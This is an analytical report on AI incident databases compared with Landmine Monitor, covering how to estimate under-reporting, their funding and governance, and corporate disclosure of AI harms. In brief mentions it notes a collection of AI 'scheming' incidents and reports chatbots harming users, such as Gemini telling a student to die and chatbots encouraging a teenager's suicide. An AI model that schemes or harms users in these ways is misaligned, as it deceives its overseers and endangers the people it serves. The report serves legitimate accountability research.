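Epidemiologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many cases went unrecorded. Biologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark one catch, release it, and count how many marked fish turn up in the next.

Imagine two lists of AI incidents for the same year, with 400 events on one and 300 on the other. If 100 events appear on both, the lists record 600 different events between them. The second list contains 100 of the first list's 400 events, or a quarter. If it also caught a quarter of all the events that took place, its 300 entries are a quarter of the total, which must be 1,200. The general formula is:

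N = n1 × n2 / m

Here N is the estimated total, n1 and n2 are the lengths of the lists, and m is the number of events they share. In this example the two lists together would have missed 600 events, half of the total.

The calculation assumes that both lists cover the same period and places and use the same definition. Every entry must be real and appear only once on its list, and whoever compares the lists must be able to tell when two entries describe the same event. An event's presence on one list must not affect its chance of being on the other. On at least one of the lists, every event must have had the same chance of inclusion.

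AI databases break several of these assumptions. Mengesha and colleagues think the AIID and OECD AIM probably share many sources. Shared sources increase the overlap between two lists, which makes them look much more complete than they are. Suppose that 50 of the 100 shared events are on both lists only because their compilers read the same press. Independent lists would have shared only the other 50, so the formula gives 400 × 300 / 50, or 2,400 events in total. The lists still record 600 events, but the estimated number they missed rises from 600 to 1,800.

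The MIT tracker is an extreme case because everything on it comes from the AIID. The formula would therefore return the size of the AIID, implying that the AIID had missed nothing. A similar error occurs even when the lists have separate sources, because any editor is likely to hear of a fatal crash but few will hear of a wrongly delayed payment.

Other mistakes push the estimate up. If someone failed to match 20 of the 100 shared events because their titles differed, the estimate would rise from 1,200 to 1,500. Lists that cover different kinds of incidents also overlap too little. For example, the scheming incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected from users' posts hardly overlap with the AIID, so applying the formula to those two lists would produce a huge number with little meaning.

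A better pair of lists, such as a regulator's crash reports and insurance claims, would come from people who learn of harm in different ways. Even then, the method could not count events that had no chance of appearing on either list, such as the secret scoring of job applicants.

Mengesha and colleagues treat the databases' counts as a minimum, which is the safer approach. They argue that under-reporting is so severe that even a database with some duplicates probably contains fewer incidents than occurred. This is plausible for chatbot conversations but less certain for fatal robotaxi crashes, which get so much coverage that duplicates could outnumber omissions.

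### A study of harm to children

In October 2026, Jiao and colleagues published an analysis of 1,331 reported AI incidents involving children. They took 1,143 from OECD AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID, so 86% of the incidents came from the OECD's automated search of the news. They included an event if AI was materially involved, it affected at least one person under 18, and the report had enough detail to classify the harm and what had gone wrong. A credible risk of harm was enough, so some of their incidents could be hazards under the OECD's definition.

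The largest group, with 475 incidents, concerned children's dignity and how AI systems depicted them. In 2023, for example, students at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude images of female classmates. Sexualised depiction and sexual exploitation together accounted for 447 incidents, a third of the collection. Another 409 involved psychological harm, including compulsive use and self-harm, and 85 involved physical harm or damage to health.

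As Jiao and colleagues acknowledge, these numbers show which harms reach the public record, not which are most common among children. A child may slowly become dependent on a chatbot without anything happening that anyone would report. The data also include no child's own account, because every incident came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or company.

The researchers also classified the most immediate cause of each of the 1,331 incidents. They attributed 779 to the way people or organisations had deployed or governed a system, 297 to misuse, 196 to the model's behaviour or a technical failure, and 59 to the handling of private data. They conclude that testing models cannot by itself anticipate the harms most often documented for children. This is probably right about the fake images, since the software did what its users wanted. But news reports seldom contain technical details,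 which makes a model defect harder to identify than a broken rule or a malicious user, so the true share of technical failures could be higher.

Reported incidents rose sharply after 2022. The study cannot show how much of the rise was due to more harm, because it has no figures for how many children used AI or how often. The researchers also did not record the country, the company that built or deployed the system, or how the incident became public, so they cannot compare companies or tell whether regulators had found incidents that journalists missed. Most of the underlying reports were in English. The databases may also have listed related events separately.

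Jiao and colleagues recommend that mandatory incident reports include the child's age band, whether the child was using the system or only appeared in its output, and where the system was in use. With those details, an analyst could at least distinguish a child harmed while talking to a chatbot from one whose classmates had put her photograph into an app she had never used.

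## Funding, governance and relations with those being watched

Governments have paid for much of Landmine Monitor's work, and campaigners against mines have done most of the research. A sceptic could suspect the researchers of exaggerating the problem to help the campaign, or of being too lenient with the governments that fund them. Readers could have similar doubts about the AI databases, although their backers are different. A reader of an entry about a company may want to know whether that company, or one of its suppliers, helps to pay the editors.

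### Governments as donors

Seven governments and the Open Society Institute, a private foundation, gave or pledged about US$1.14 million for the Monitor's first report, in 1999. Contributions to the 2004 report totalled US$1.96 million. Mary Wareham writes in her chapter for Borrie and Martin Randin that sixteen countries contributed to it. The European Commission and the UN children's agency UNICEF also gave money. In an endnote, Wareham gives the number of governments as eleven but names sixteen, so "eleven" is probably a slip.

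The extra donors made it easier for the Monitor to survive losing one. If all donors had given equally, losing one would have cut the budget by an eighth in 1999 and an eighteenth in 2004. Canada probably gave much more than an equal share of the first budget. Its government reported providing $450,000 for the Monitor, or about US$300,000 if the figure was in Canadian dollars. That is roughly a quarter of the total, assuming it all went to the first report.

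Even in 2004 the budget was small for a report on every country. It came to less than US$18,000 for each of the 110 researchers, before any spending on editors or printing.

Some of the donors explained in Landmine Monitor's first report why they supported it. Austria said it had contributed because it cared about openness. It expected governments and journalists to compare the Monitor with official statements and draw their own conclusions. Belgium's foreign minister wrote that governments and NGOs each had to preserve their autonomy. Donors may also have acted out of self-interest, since a government that keeps the treaty has little to fear from a monitor and can use its findings to put pressure on governments that don't.

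These statements were in an appendix, under a notice that the contributors did not necessarily endorse the rest of the report and that the Monitor did not vouch for what they had written. Readers needed that notice for statements like Canada's, which listed its spending country by country and mentioned the awards its videos about the ban had won. It would have been a poor assessment of Canada's record, but readers could see that Canada had written it.

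### Researchers who were also campaigners

A core group of five ICBL members ran the Monitor. Handicap International worked on rehabilitation, Norwegian People's Aid cleared mines, and Human Rights Watch did research and advocacy. The other two were the Canadian and Kenyan campaigns against mines. Human Rights Watch led the group until 2004, when Mines Action Canada took over.

Goose and Wareham wrote in the UNIDIR journal in 1999 that the core group had overall responsibility for the Monitor and made its decisions. The ICBL made its decisions separately. Most researchers still wore two "hats", in Wareham's words, representing the campaign in their country while reporting on that country for the Monitor. The two organisations tried to divide the work, with the Monitor publishing mainly facts and the ICBL usually presenting the analysis and recommendations in public. Wareham admits that outsiders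 could find this confusing.

The separation made it harder for a campaign office to change an awkward finding just before publication. But its value was limited, because all five members of the core group belonged to the ICBL and shared its goals.

Some of the organisations overseeing the Monitor also had a financial interest in its subject. According to Austria's statement, NGOs and international agencies did most of the work of clearing mines and helping victims, and governments paid for most of it. The Monitor reported on whether governments were paying enough, so Handicap International and Norwegian People's Aid were helping to oversee research that could bring more money to organisations like theirs. This gave them a reason to exaggerate the mine problem. The best evidence that they did not is that the Monitor published reasons to doubt its own casualty figures and called the most alarming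 estimates of buried mines discredited.

Much of what outsiders know about these arrangements comes from Wareham. According to the summary of Wareham (2006), in *What if No One's Watching*, she was the Monitor's global research coordinator from 1999 to 2005. Her facts about donors and committees are easy to check, and she is frank about exhausted researchers and confused outsiders, but her judgements about how well the Monitor worked deserve more caution.

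The Monitor and the campaign now look closer than they did in her account. In *Landmine Monitor 2025*, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines describes a Monitoring and Research Committee that oversees the Monitor's plans and publications. It is a standing committee of the campaign's governance board. Its members come from five NGOs (three of them from the original core group), the Monitor's editorial team and the campaign's senior staff. Some members review a report they helped write. Mark Hiznay, for example, represents Human Rights Watch on the committee and belongs to the ban policy team, which Wareham leads. Few people know this subject well, so some overlap is hard to avoid, but a reviewer with no ties to the campaign would reassure sceptics more.

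Facts and advocacy have also become less clearly separated. In a press release for the 2025 report, Landmine Monitor (2025) quoted its own funding editor, Ruth Bottomley, as saying that the decline in money for victims "must be urgently reversed". Under the arrangement Wareham described, the ICBL would normally have made that demand. The following year, Human Rights Watch published its own statement on the day the new edition came out, under a headline about how new use and production of mines "undermine" the treaty. Readers can ignore the demands and still use the figures, but they have to tell the two apart.

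### Working with officials

The Monitor's researchers worked closely with the governments they covered. They commented on drafts of some transparency reports, and officials invited them to watch stockpiles being destroyed. Governments also showed their support by hosting the Monitor's yearly global meeting. Between 1998 and 2004, the researchers met in Ireland, Canada, Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands, France, Italy, and Bosnia and Herzegovina. They also held one meeting in the United States, which had not joined the treaty.

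ICBL members commented on draft laws to enforce the ban, sometimes organised the public hearings on them, and in a few cases helped to write them. In Japan and Thailand, the campaign worked with local authorities to win support for destroying stockpiles. This cooperation gave campaigners access and brought governments favourable news coverage, which Wareham says they appreciated.

Such cooperation could compromise a monitor. A researcher who has advised a ministry on its transparency report may not want to point out what is missing from it. A researcher who gets figures from the same official every year also has a reason not to annoy that official. The conflict is even clearer with the new laws, because the Monitor counted how many countries had passed one, and a campaigner who had helped to write a weak law would have been badly placed to criticize it. The ICBL often passed legal work to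 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which had more lawyers, and this probably reduced the problem.

### Criticism of donors

The Monitor and the ICBL criticised governments that were paying for the research. In their 1999 article, which drew on the first report, Goose and Wareham objected to laws and official statements in the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that protected soldiers who took part in joint operations with an ally that used mines. The ICBL considered these protections contrary to the spirit of the treaty. The United Kingdom and Canada had both helped to fund the report.

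Goose and Wareham also listed seven countries where the United States was storing antipersonnel mines, including the United Kingdom and Norway, another donor. They wrote that a state party allowing this would certainly violate the spirit of the treaty and probably its letter. Norway hosted the researchers' global meeting that year.

Australia and New Zealand were not among the donors in 1999, but both contributed to the 2004 report, so the criticism had not put them off. The Monitor kept raising the subject when Australia fought alongside the United States in Afghanistan and Iraq. Even Turkey, which the Monitor named in 1999 as a country that had apparently been laying mines, was helping to fund the Monitor in 2004, though it had denied the allegation.

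By 2005 the International Campaign to Ban Landmines was pressing the five states parties that kept the most mines for training. Two of them, Turkey with 16,000 and Sweden with 14,798, had contributed to the 2004 report, while Brazil, Algeria and Bangladesh had not. This is good evidence of equal treatment because the campaign chose its targets by the number of mines they had declared, which left little room to favour contributors.

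The criticism of joint operations involved more judgement and was gentler. Goose and Wareham accepted that the four governments only meant to protect their soldiers, but described the ICBL as "particularly appalled" by Angola, Guinea-Bissau and Senegal. Those three had reportedly laid mines after signing the treaty, which is much worse than passing a badly worded law, so the difference in tone is weak evidence of favouritism.

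In all these cases, funding the Monitor did not protect a government from criticism. But the cases cannot show whether the Monitor's editors ever softened or dropped a finding about a donor. A researcher could test that by comparing how the Monitor treated donor and non-donor governments that had done the same thing, across many countries and years.

The Monitor was also fortunate in its donors. None of the countries facing its most serious allegations, such as Angola, Myanmar and Uganda, funded the 1999 or 2004 report, so the editors seldom had to choose between publishing a grave accusation and keeping a large grant. A monitor of AI harms that took money from the biggest AI companies would face that choice much more often.

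### American money in 2025

In November 2025 the Monitor listed ten state donors: Australia, Austria, Canada, France, Germany, Luxembourg, Norway, Switzerland, the United States and the Holy See. It also had private donors. Eight of the sixteen countries that contributed in 2004 were still on the list, while Belgium, Denmark, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Sweden, Turkey and the United Kingdom were not. The list gives no amounts, so readers can't tell how much the Monitor depends on any one donor.

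The United States has never joined the treaty, and the Monitor could not spend American money on ban policy, the part of the report that covers who uses, makes and stockpiles mines. It could spend the money on research about contaminated land, casualties, clearance, risk education, help for victims and the funding of all this work. American money therefore did not directly pay the people who assess American policy on mines. This protection is incomplete because a grant for casualty research frees other donors' money for ban policy, and the Monitor might have to cut both if Washington withdrew its grant.

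The Monitor could use American money for research on the funding of mine clearance, which meant reporting on its own donor. The United States was the world's largest donor to mine action. Early in 2025 it froze foreign aid, and it then ended several programmes. Bottomley, who leads the Monitor's research on funding, told UN News that dependence on a few major donors, "particularly the United States", had left the whole field vulnerable. The United States was on the Monitor's list of donors at the time. Her criticism was fairly mild and the decision was already well known, but a monitor afraid of losing its grant could have blamed "budget pressures" without naming a donor.

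### Who pays for the AI databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is open about who runs it. Its parent body, the Responsible AI Collaborative, publishes its Form 990, the annual return that American non-profits file with the tax authorities. The three voting board members are Patrick Hall, a business-school professor with ties to AI risk consultancies; Heather Frase, who heads Veraitech and advises Virginia Tech on testing AI; and Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University. None of their biographies mentions a current job at a large AI developer, but some people who have contributed many incidents to the database have past or present jobs at Google and Microsoft.

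However, the page still describes Helen Toner, a former board member of the Collaborative, as a director of OpenAI. She left OpenAI's board in 2023, so a reader looking for conflicts of interest would find one that no longer exists.

Much of the practical help has come from UL Research Institutes, an American safety-science organisation. In AI Incident Database's *Researching AI Incidents to Build a Safer Future* (2024), the Collaborative's board announced a partnership with UL's Digital Safety Research Institute, which has since supplied engineers and designers. UL is also linked to the database through a machine-intelligence safety centre that Hammond founded with UL money. UL Research Institutes' *DSRI Partners With Responsible AI Collaborative to Research AI Incidents* names the centre as one of several organisations that form the Collaborative. UL's interest in safety seems to fit the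 database's purpose, but so much help from one organisation makes the AIID vulnerable if UL's priorities change.

In January 2026, AI Incident Database's *Funding the AIID* appealed for corporate sponsors. The database's hosting costs had jumped the month before, when traffic outgrew what its servers could handle for free. In November 2025, users had transferred enough data to download the whole database nearly 80,000 times. McGregor, who wrote the appeal, doubted that philanthropic money was well suited to maintenance, though he invited anyone who disagreed to get in touch. He thought the best source of lasting income would be the governance, risk and compliance industry, whose firms help other companies manage risks and follow rules.

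The Collaborative therefore planned a one-year trial with a small group of sponsors, led by Trustible, a company that sells AI governance software. Sponsors would get early and guaranteed access to incident data, chances to promote their brands, and "direct input into the development of the database".

These sponsors would be safer than AI developers because they would seldom be the subject of an entry, but they have their own interests. Compliance firms sell more when their customers worry about AI incidents, so they might like the database to be long and alarming. Some of their customers may also appear in it and would prefer not to. The appeal does not define "direct input", which could range from suggesting a better search tool to having a say in which events count as incidents. Early access is also a concern if a sponsor can warn a client about an entry before the public sees it. The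 Monitor also shows governments some allegations before publication, but it does so to let them reply, whether or not they are donors.

Much less information is available about who pays for the AIAAIC repository. Its claim to be independent may well be true, but a published list of donors and amounts would let readers judge it.

Governments and a private foundation support the OECD's monitor, which probably makes it more stable than it would be at a small non-profit. The OECD's member governments also use AI, for example in policing and welfare, so the monitor sometimes covers them. No editor chooses the entries, so a government would find it hard to have one quietly left out. However, the software uses OpenAI's models to classify the news, including news about OpenAI. This may not affect the results, and the OECD could check by running a sample through another company's model.

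### Why incident data stays private

Few of these arrangements give outsiders access to what AI companies know about their own failures. In his June 2026 article, McGregor blames this mainly on liability. Under tort law, which covers compensation for injuries, a person suing for damages has to establish that harm occurred. An internal incident file records harm and often explains its cause, and the plaintiff's lawyers can demand to see it in a lawsuit. The more honest and detailed engineers are when they write the file, the more useful it is to someone suing the company.

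McGregor thinks this danger is growing as courts start to treat digital services as products that can be defective. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits waiting on the outcome. He also points to Character.AI's settlement over a teenager's suicide and to the rising number of suits against OpenAI.

Companies still collect a lot of relevant information under other names, such as user complaints and bug reports. McGregor advises them to gather incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn the lessons into engineering requirements in a way that does not add to their liability. He is working with Arcadia Impact on how to do this. The plan could make a company's own products safer, but it would do little for anyone else, because a rival with the same fault would never hear about it. It would therefore not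 solve the problem that led McGregor to start the database, which was that companies kept repeating one another's mistakes.

He has a different explanation for governments, which already collect data on air accidents, bad reactions to drugs and dangerous consumer goods. Information about AI harms could expose powerful companies to lawsuits, so any agency that tried to gather it would face a political fight. The American consumer safety agency had to fight for the authority to publish data on product hazards, and people still contest that authority. Cataloguing software vulnerabilities is less controversial. Governments have helped to do it for decades, and most people accept that it benefits both companies and the public.

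McGregor therefore recommends that governments begin with AI security incidents, label them clearly as such, and expand to other harms once they have the staff and experience. This is politically shrewd, but it delays monitoring of some of the worst harms. Cases where a chatbot encourages a teenager to kill himself, or a benefits office's software wrongly stops payments, would have to wait because they don't involve a security breach.

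Liability discourages reporting but doesn't always prevent it. Companies that run driverless cars can also face lawsuits, but they report crashes to the American road-safety regulator because they have to. Crashes are hard to hide, however, and a company can report one without explaining what its engineers think went wrong. It is probably easier to make companies disclose an incident by law than to make them candid about its cause.

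### Blameless reporting and naming

McGregor wants AI companies to encourage candour by adopting the "blameless" safety culture he admires in aviation. In that culture, the first failure of a given kind is "an opportunity to learn, not an occasion for punishment". People report their mistakes because they trust that others will use the reports to prevent the next accident. An engineer who expects to lose her job for admitting an error will probably keep quiet, which prevents others from fixing the cause.

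This is a good argument for protecting the engineer, but a weaker one for hiding her employer's name. When an airliner crashes, the public learns which airline was flying it, even if investigators care more about preventing another crash than punishing the pilot.

Leaving out companies' names has serious drawbacks. Suppose ten chatbot companies together report a hundred dangerous conversations, and seventy involve the same product. Parents who saw only an anonymous total would learn that chatbots sometimes fail, but not which one to keep away from their children, and a regulator would not know where to start. Anonymity also makes errors harder to find, because outsiders can't compare a report with other evidence about the company, and a company can't correct a claim if it doesn't know the claim is about it.

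Victims have the most to lose from confidentiality, because the internal file that worries a company's lawyers may be the only good evidence of why they were hurt. If every such file became confidential to encourage learning, future users might be safer, but people already injured would find it harder to get compensation.

The Monitor has both worked with governments and criticised them. Its researchers helped officials improve their reports, and the ICBL gave Ecuador the chance to correct what its delegate called a mistake. They also named governments that appeared to have broken the treaty. Governments could resent being named, but they still owed a transparency report the following April, whereas a company that shares AI incidents voluntarily can stop doing so.

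The best policy on naming companies depends on where a monitor gets its evidence. A scheme that relies on companies to report their own incidents may have to leave their names out of what it publishes, at least at first. A monitor that works from court records, journalism and victims' accounts has much less to lose by naming a company. The AIID is in an awkward position because it names companies in its entries while hoping that they will share their own incidents. McGregor attributes their reluctance to fear of lawsuits, but some companies may also not want to help a database that lists their failures.

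## How findings change conduct

Landmine Monitor cannot fine a government or order it to do anything, so its findings change conduct only when somebody else acts on them, usually another government, a journalist, or an official in the country concerned. The Mine Ban Treaty's meetings bring many of these people together on dates known in advance. AI incident databases have no equivalent meeting, and it is hard to find a case in which an entry demonstrably led a company to change something.

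### From a report to a decision

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) still times the Monitor's release to the states parties' annual meeting, as it did in Maputo in 1999. The Monitor's editors launched the 2025 edition on 1 December at a press conference hosted by UNIDIR (2025). The annual meeting opened the same day, according to Mines Action Canada's *New report findings lead Nobel Peace Laureate to call for the defense*, so reporters could question delegates about the new findings.

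Governments also discuss the treaty between annual meetings, in committees they set up in 1999. In her chapter for Borrie and Martin Randin, Mary Wareham describes these sessions, in which the ICBL takes part, as unusually informal for arms control. A government can ask another a question there without seeming to accuse it, as a formal request for clarification under Article 8 would. The government that answers can also correct itself without much embarrassment.

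Some of the pressure worked inside governments. For example, officials used the Monitor's requests to get stockpile figures from reluctant defence ministries. Wareham does not name these officials, perhaps to protect them, so outsiders cannot check this account.

The ICBL also got governments to make new commitments. At the treaty's first review conference, in Nairobi in 2004, states parties promised to report how they planned to use the mines they kept for training and how they had actually used them. The ICBL had pressed for this promise, and more governments then supplied the details. The Monitor's researchers also repeatedly asked four countries outside the treaty, Egypt, Finland, Israel and Poland, to state in writing that they no longer produced mines. All four eventually did. Egypt had claimed for years that it ended production in 1988, but it made this a formal public policy only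 at the Nairobi conference. If that claim was true, the Monitor got Egypt to make a formal commitment but did not change its production.

### Ecuador and Turkmenistan

Wareham credits the Monitor with getting Ecuador to cut the number of mines it would keep for training from 170,344 to 16,000. But Ecuador had been handing over the rest of the mines for destruction since March 2000, about two months before the ICBL and then other governments questioned the first figure. This supports the Ecuadorian delegate's explanation that the first figure was a mistake, because a government that meant to keep every mine would not already have been sending some away.

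The later cut is better evidence of influence. Ecuador announced in September 2001 that it would reduce the 16,000 mines to 4,000, and by April 2003 it had 3,970. The ICBL kept reminding governments that most of them considered tens of thousands too many, and the cut took Ecuador below that level. Pressure was probably part of the reason, although the army may also have found that it needed fewer mines.

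In 2003 Turkmenistan chose to keep 69,200 mines for training. The ICBL and other states parties criticised the decision, and in 2004 the government said it would destroy all of them by the end of the year. It invited ICBL representatives to watch, and its military engineers later described the work to a treaty committee. This is stronger evidence than Ecuador's case because Turkmenistan had clearly meant its first decision, and nobody suggested that the figure was an error. However, Turkmenistan may have cared more about criticism from other governments than from campaigners.

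Neither country gave up much by destroying these mines, because the treaty allowed their armies to use them only for training, not in war.

### Uganda and Angola

The Monitor had much less effect on armies accused of laying mines during a war. In 2001 it reported that Ugandan forces had used mines in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, particularly in the battle for Kisangani in June 2000. Uganda denied this, but in September 2001 it agreed to the ICBL's suggestion of a full investigation. In February 2002 it told a treaty committee that a joint commission with Rwanda, which was investigating the conduct of the fighting, would also examine the mine allegations. Uganda then said nothing more in public for a year and a half. When the ICBL complained in September 2003, Uganda replied that the investigation was finished and that it would not publish the report.

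The ICBL had taken much the same approach with Uganda as with Ecuador, but Uganda could put off its critics by promising an inquiry. Any other state party could have sent Uganda a formal request for clarification under Article 8, but Wareham writes that it was unclear what, if anything, they had done. Uganda did make one easy concession to the campaign, and Wareham lists it among the governments that reduced the number of mines they kept for training. But it withheld a report that might have shown a serious breach.

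Angolan officials did not deny that the army was still using mines in the years before the April 2002 peace agreements. The ICBL publicised this in the press and condemned it at the states parties' meetings. Wareham calls such naming and shaming one of the campaign's most powerful tools, but concedes that Angola shows its limits. A government fighting a civil war may care more about winning than about its reputation, and one that openly admits a violation has already accepted some embarrassment.

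The end of the war probably did more than publicity to stop the Angolan army from laying mines. In 2024 Angola disposed of the last 511 mines it had kept for training, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), but the war had ended more than twenty years earlier.

### Five governments leave the treaty

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025 that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. Finland followed on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Human Rights Watch (2025) explained that a withdrawal takes effect after six months unless the government reconsiders or is in an armed conflict. The three Baltic states completed theirs in December, according to Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026), and Finland's was due in January. Poland was the last to leave, on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). MAG, a British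 mine-clearance charity, calls the withdrawals a historic first for the treaty in *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026).

All five European governments that decided to leave the Mine Ban Treaty cited the threat to their security after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Russia has never joined the treaty and has used mines extensively in the war. On 17 June 2025, ten days before the Baltic states gave notice, a Cambodian mine survivor handed the treaty's president an appeal from 101 Nobel laureates, according to Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025). None of the five governments reversed its decision, although at least 22 states parties, the UN Secretary-General and the International Committee of the Red Cross also expressed concern and at least 80,000 people signed a petition.

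Ukraine could not complete a withdrawal from the treaty while it was at war, so in July 2025 it announced that it would suspend its obligations until the war ended. The Monitor's ban policy editor, Yeshua Moser-Puangsuwan, told UN News that the treaty's legal framework does not support this, and several states have objected. The 2026 report found that Ukraine had been using antipersonnel mines, according to ABC News.

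The Monitor could do little about the five withdrawals. It usually puts pressure on governments by showing that their conduct does not match their promises, but these governments withdrew openly, by the procedure the treaty provides, so there was nothing to expose. The Monitor's data was still relevant to their decision, since 84% of the people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2025 were civilians. But a government could accept that figure and still fear a Russian invasion more. Norway, however, also borders Russia and is still a state party.

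The withdrawals will also make the five countries harder to monitor, because they no longer owe a yearly transparency report and their old declarations will become less useful with time. Finland, for example, was keeping more than 12,000 mines for training, according to Landmine Monitor, but outsiders may not learn what it acquires next. Before joining the treaty, Finland and Poland had also told the Monitor in writing that they had given up production. The treaty's president has since responded to reports that a former state party may produce and deploy mines, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention Implementation Support Unit's *Convention President on Announcement of Potential Production and Deployment of Anti-Personnel Mines*.

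In a December 2025 press release, Landmine Monitor described the treaty as "stronger than ever in numbers", with 166 states parties. This was technically correct, but the five governments that were leaving had already given notice. After their withdrawals and Lebanon's joining, the total is 162. Most countries are still bound by the ban, but the number of members was a poor measure of the treaty's strength that month.

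### Why the cause is hard to prove

Even Wareham admits that the Monitor's effects are sometimes difficult to demonstrate, because governments use its findings without citing it and some change a policy without acknowledging why. She attributes the worldwide fall in mine use since the early 1990s to international condemnation as a whole and to other factors such as the end of wars, rather than to the ICBL.

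Elsewhere she writes, less cautiously, that the Monitor's attention "undoubtedly" influenced governments outside the treaty, several of which had enacted or extended bans on exporting mines. It may have, but by her own account the trade had already shrunk to a very low level, so governments gave up little by banning exports.

Kjellman (2003), in *Norms, persuasion and practice*, reviewed the Monitor's first four editions as a tool for monitoring the treaty. All four came out before the first deadline for destroying stockpiles, in March 2003, so Kjellman could examine how the Monitor worked but had little evidence yet on whether governments would keep their most expensive promises.

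In *Sticks and Stones* (2008), the political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton studied whether publicity works by comparing how governments in 145 countries treated their citizens after criticism from NGOs, the news media and the United Nations between 1975 and 2000. Criticised governments often improved political rights, but they seldom reduced killings and torture, and in some places repression increased. She suggests that some abuses are harder for a government to stop, and that some governments offset an improvement in one area with violence in another. Because critics concentrate on the worst governments, it is difficult to separate the effect of the criticism from the effect of the conditions that prompted it.

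Uganda's conduct resembles this pattern, since it cut its training mines and withheld its inquiry. But one case isn't enough to show that it deliberately traded one for the other.

In *Politics by Number* (2015), Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons found that governments were more likely to make human trafficking a crime once the American government's annual trafficking report included them, and more likely again if it put them on a watch list. The report grades countries on their efforts to stop trafficking. It did not cover every country at first, so Kelley and Simmons could compare countries that were in it with countries that were not.

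The Monitor covers the whole world, so a similar comparison isn't possible for laws enforcing the mine ban. Of the states parties, 14 had such laws in 1999 and 44 had them in 2005. The trafficking report is also much more threatening than the Monitor's, because it comes from a powerful government that can restrict aid to countries with the worst grade. A new law does not always change what the police do, so Kelley and Simmons's finding is more about legislation than trafficking itself.

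### What companies tell investors after an incident

There is no comparable study of AI incident databases, but *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of AI incidents in companies' financial filings. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be liable for misleading statements. The researchers combined the AI Incident Database (AIID), AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor into a list of 9,001 incidents, then collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or used the systems involved. They had filings from both before and after 1,901 of the incidents.

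The researchers used language models to sort each incident into one of 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security weaknesses. They then checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk before the incident, and whether it did so afterwards.

| When the company disclosed the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
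| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

In 1,049 cases, the company had not disclosed the type of risk before the incident, and it did so afterwards in only 99, about 9%. Some of those additions probably had little to do with the incident, because nearly two-thirds of the 99 incidents began in 2023 or 2024, when Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft were adding many kinds of AI risk to their filings.

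Companies rarely made existing warnings more informative. In 746 of the 845 cases where a warning already existed, they left the passage unchanged or revised it without adding anything about that type of risk. Only 23 revisions referred to the product, technology or harm in the incident. Tesla made one of these in July 2022, after a fatal crash, when it mentioned its Full Self-Driving feature by name. Across all 1,901 incidents, companies reported the incident itself 33 times.

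Companies disclosed the type of risk in 67% of system failures but in only 2% of what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms, such as disinformation. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had disclosed the first type of risk but did not disclose the second, before or after the incident. The researchers attribute this difference to companies' tendency to include a harm in their filings when it could cost them money. People can sue over a privacy violation or stop using a product, but few can make a company pay for damage to the public's access to news.

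Filings are an imperfect guide to conduct, because a company can fix a fault without telling investors or add a warning without changing anything else. The study also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. Most importantly, it tests the effect of the incidents rather than the effect of the databases, and Tesla would have known about a fatal crash even if no editor had recorded it.

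Allmendinger and colleagues describe some real changes, which they attribute to pressure from regulators, courts or the press. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars after an accident in October 2023. Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook in November 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Snap added safeguards to its chatbot, My AI.

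They also cite research in which public disclosure itself seems to have helped. Injuries among American miners fell after mine operators had to include safety records in their financial filings. Several AI providers reduced the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made the gaps public. An audit has an advantage over an incident entry because somebody can repeat the test on the next version to see whether it has improved. An editor who records one wrongful arrest cannot easily tell whether the next version of the software would have made the same mistake.

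### Who responds to an AI harm

The AIID's editors began tagging responses to incidents in 2023, hoping that companies would explain what had gone wrong. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined the results. By March 2025 the database had 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, of which the editors had tagged 163 as responses. These concerned 48 incidents. Only five were official responses of the kind the editors wanted, and no company appeared to have submitted one directly. (The paper gives the total as 64 in one place, but its percentages fit 163.)

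Even the official responses contained little that another company could use. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages. A company whose security robot had hit a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre issued an incident report. Google admitted that Gemini had produced inaccurate historical images. The companies said they would learn from these incidents but didn't say what they had learned or would do differently.

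The other tagged reports were mostly comments that companies had given to journalists or regulators, often blaming somebody else, and reactions from victims, campaigners and legislators. Incidents in which the same organisation had built and deployed the system made up 45% of the database but only 33% of those with a tagged response. Incidents in which nobody knew who had built or deployed the system made up 9.4% of the database and 29% of those with a response. Most of these involved deepfakes, and the responses came from people demanding action. The 29% therefore reflects how strongly the public can react when the culprit is unknown, rather than any greater willingness among anonymous culprits to explain themselves.

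Richards and colleagues also suggest that companies respond better to organisations than to individual users. Microsoft wrote a blog post about Tay, but when another of its systems harmed an organisation, it opened an official inquiry within a month. Richards and colleagues call this evidence tentative, which seems right, since a company's policies can change between incidents.

Some of the more substantial responses came through the courts. Detroit's police changed how they used facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit, but continued to defend the technology.

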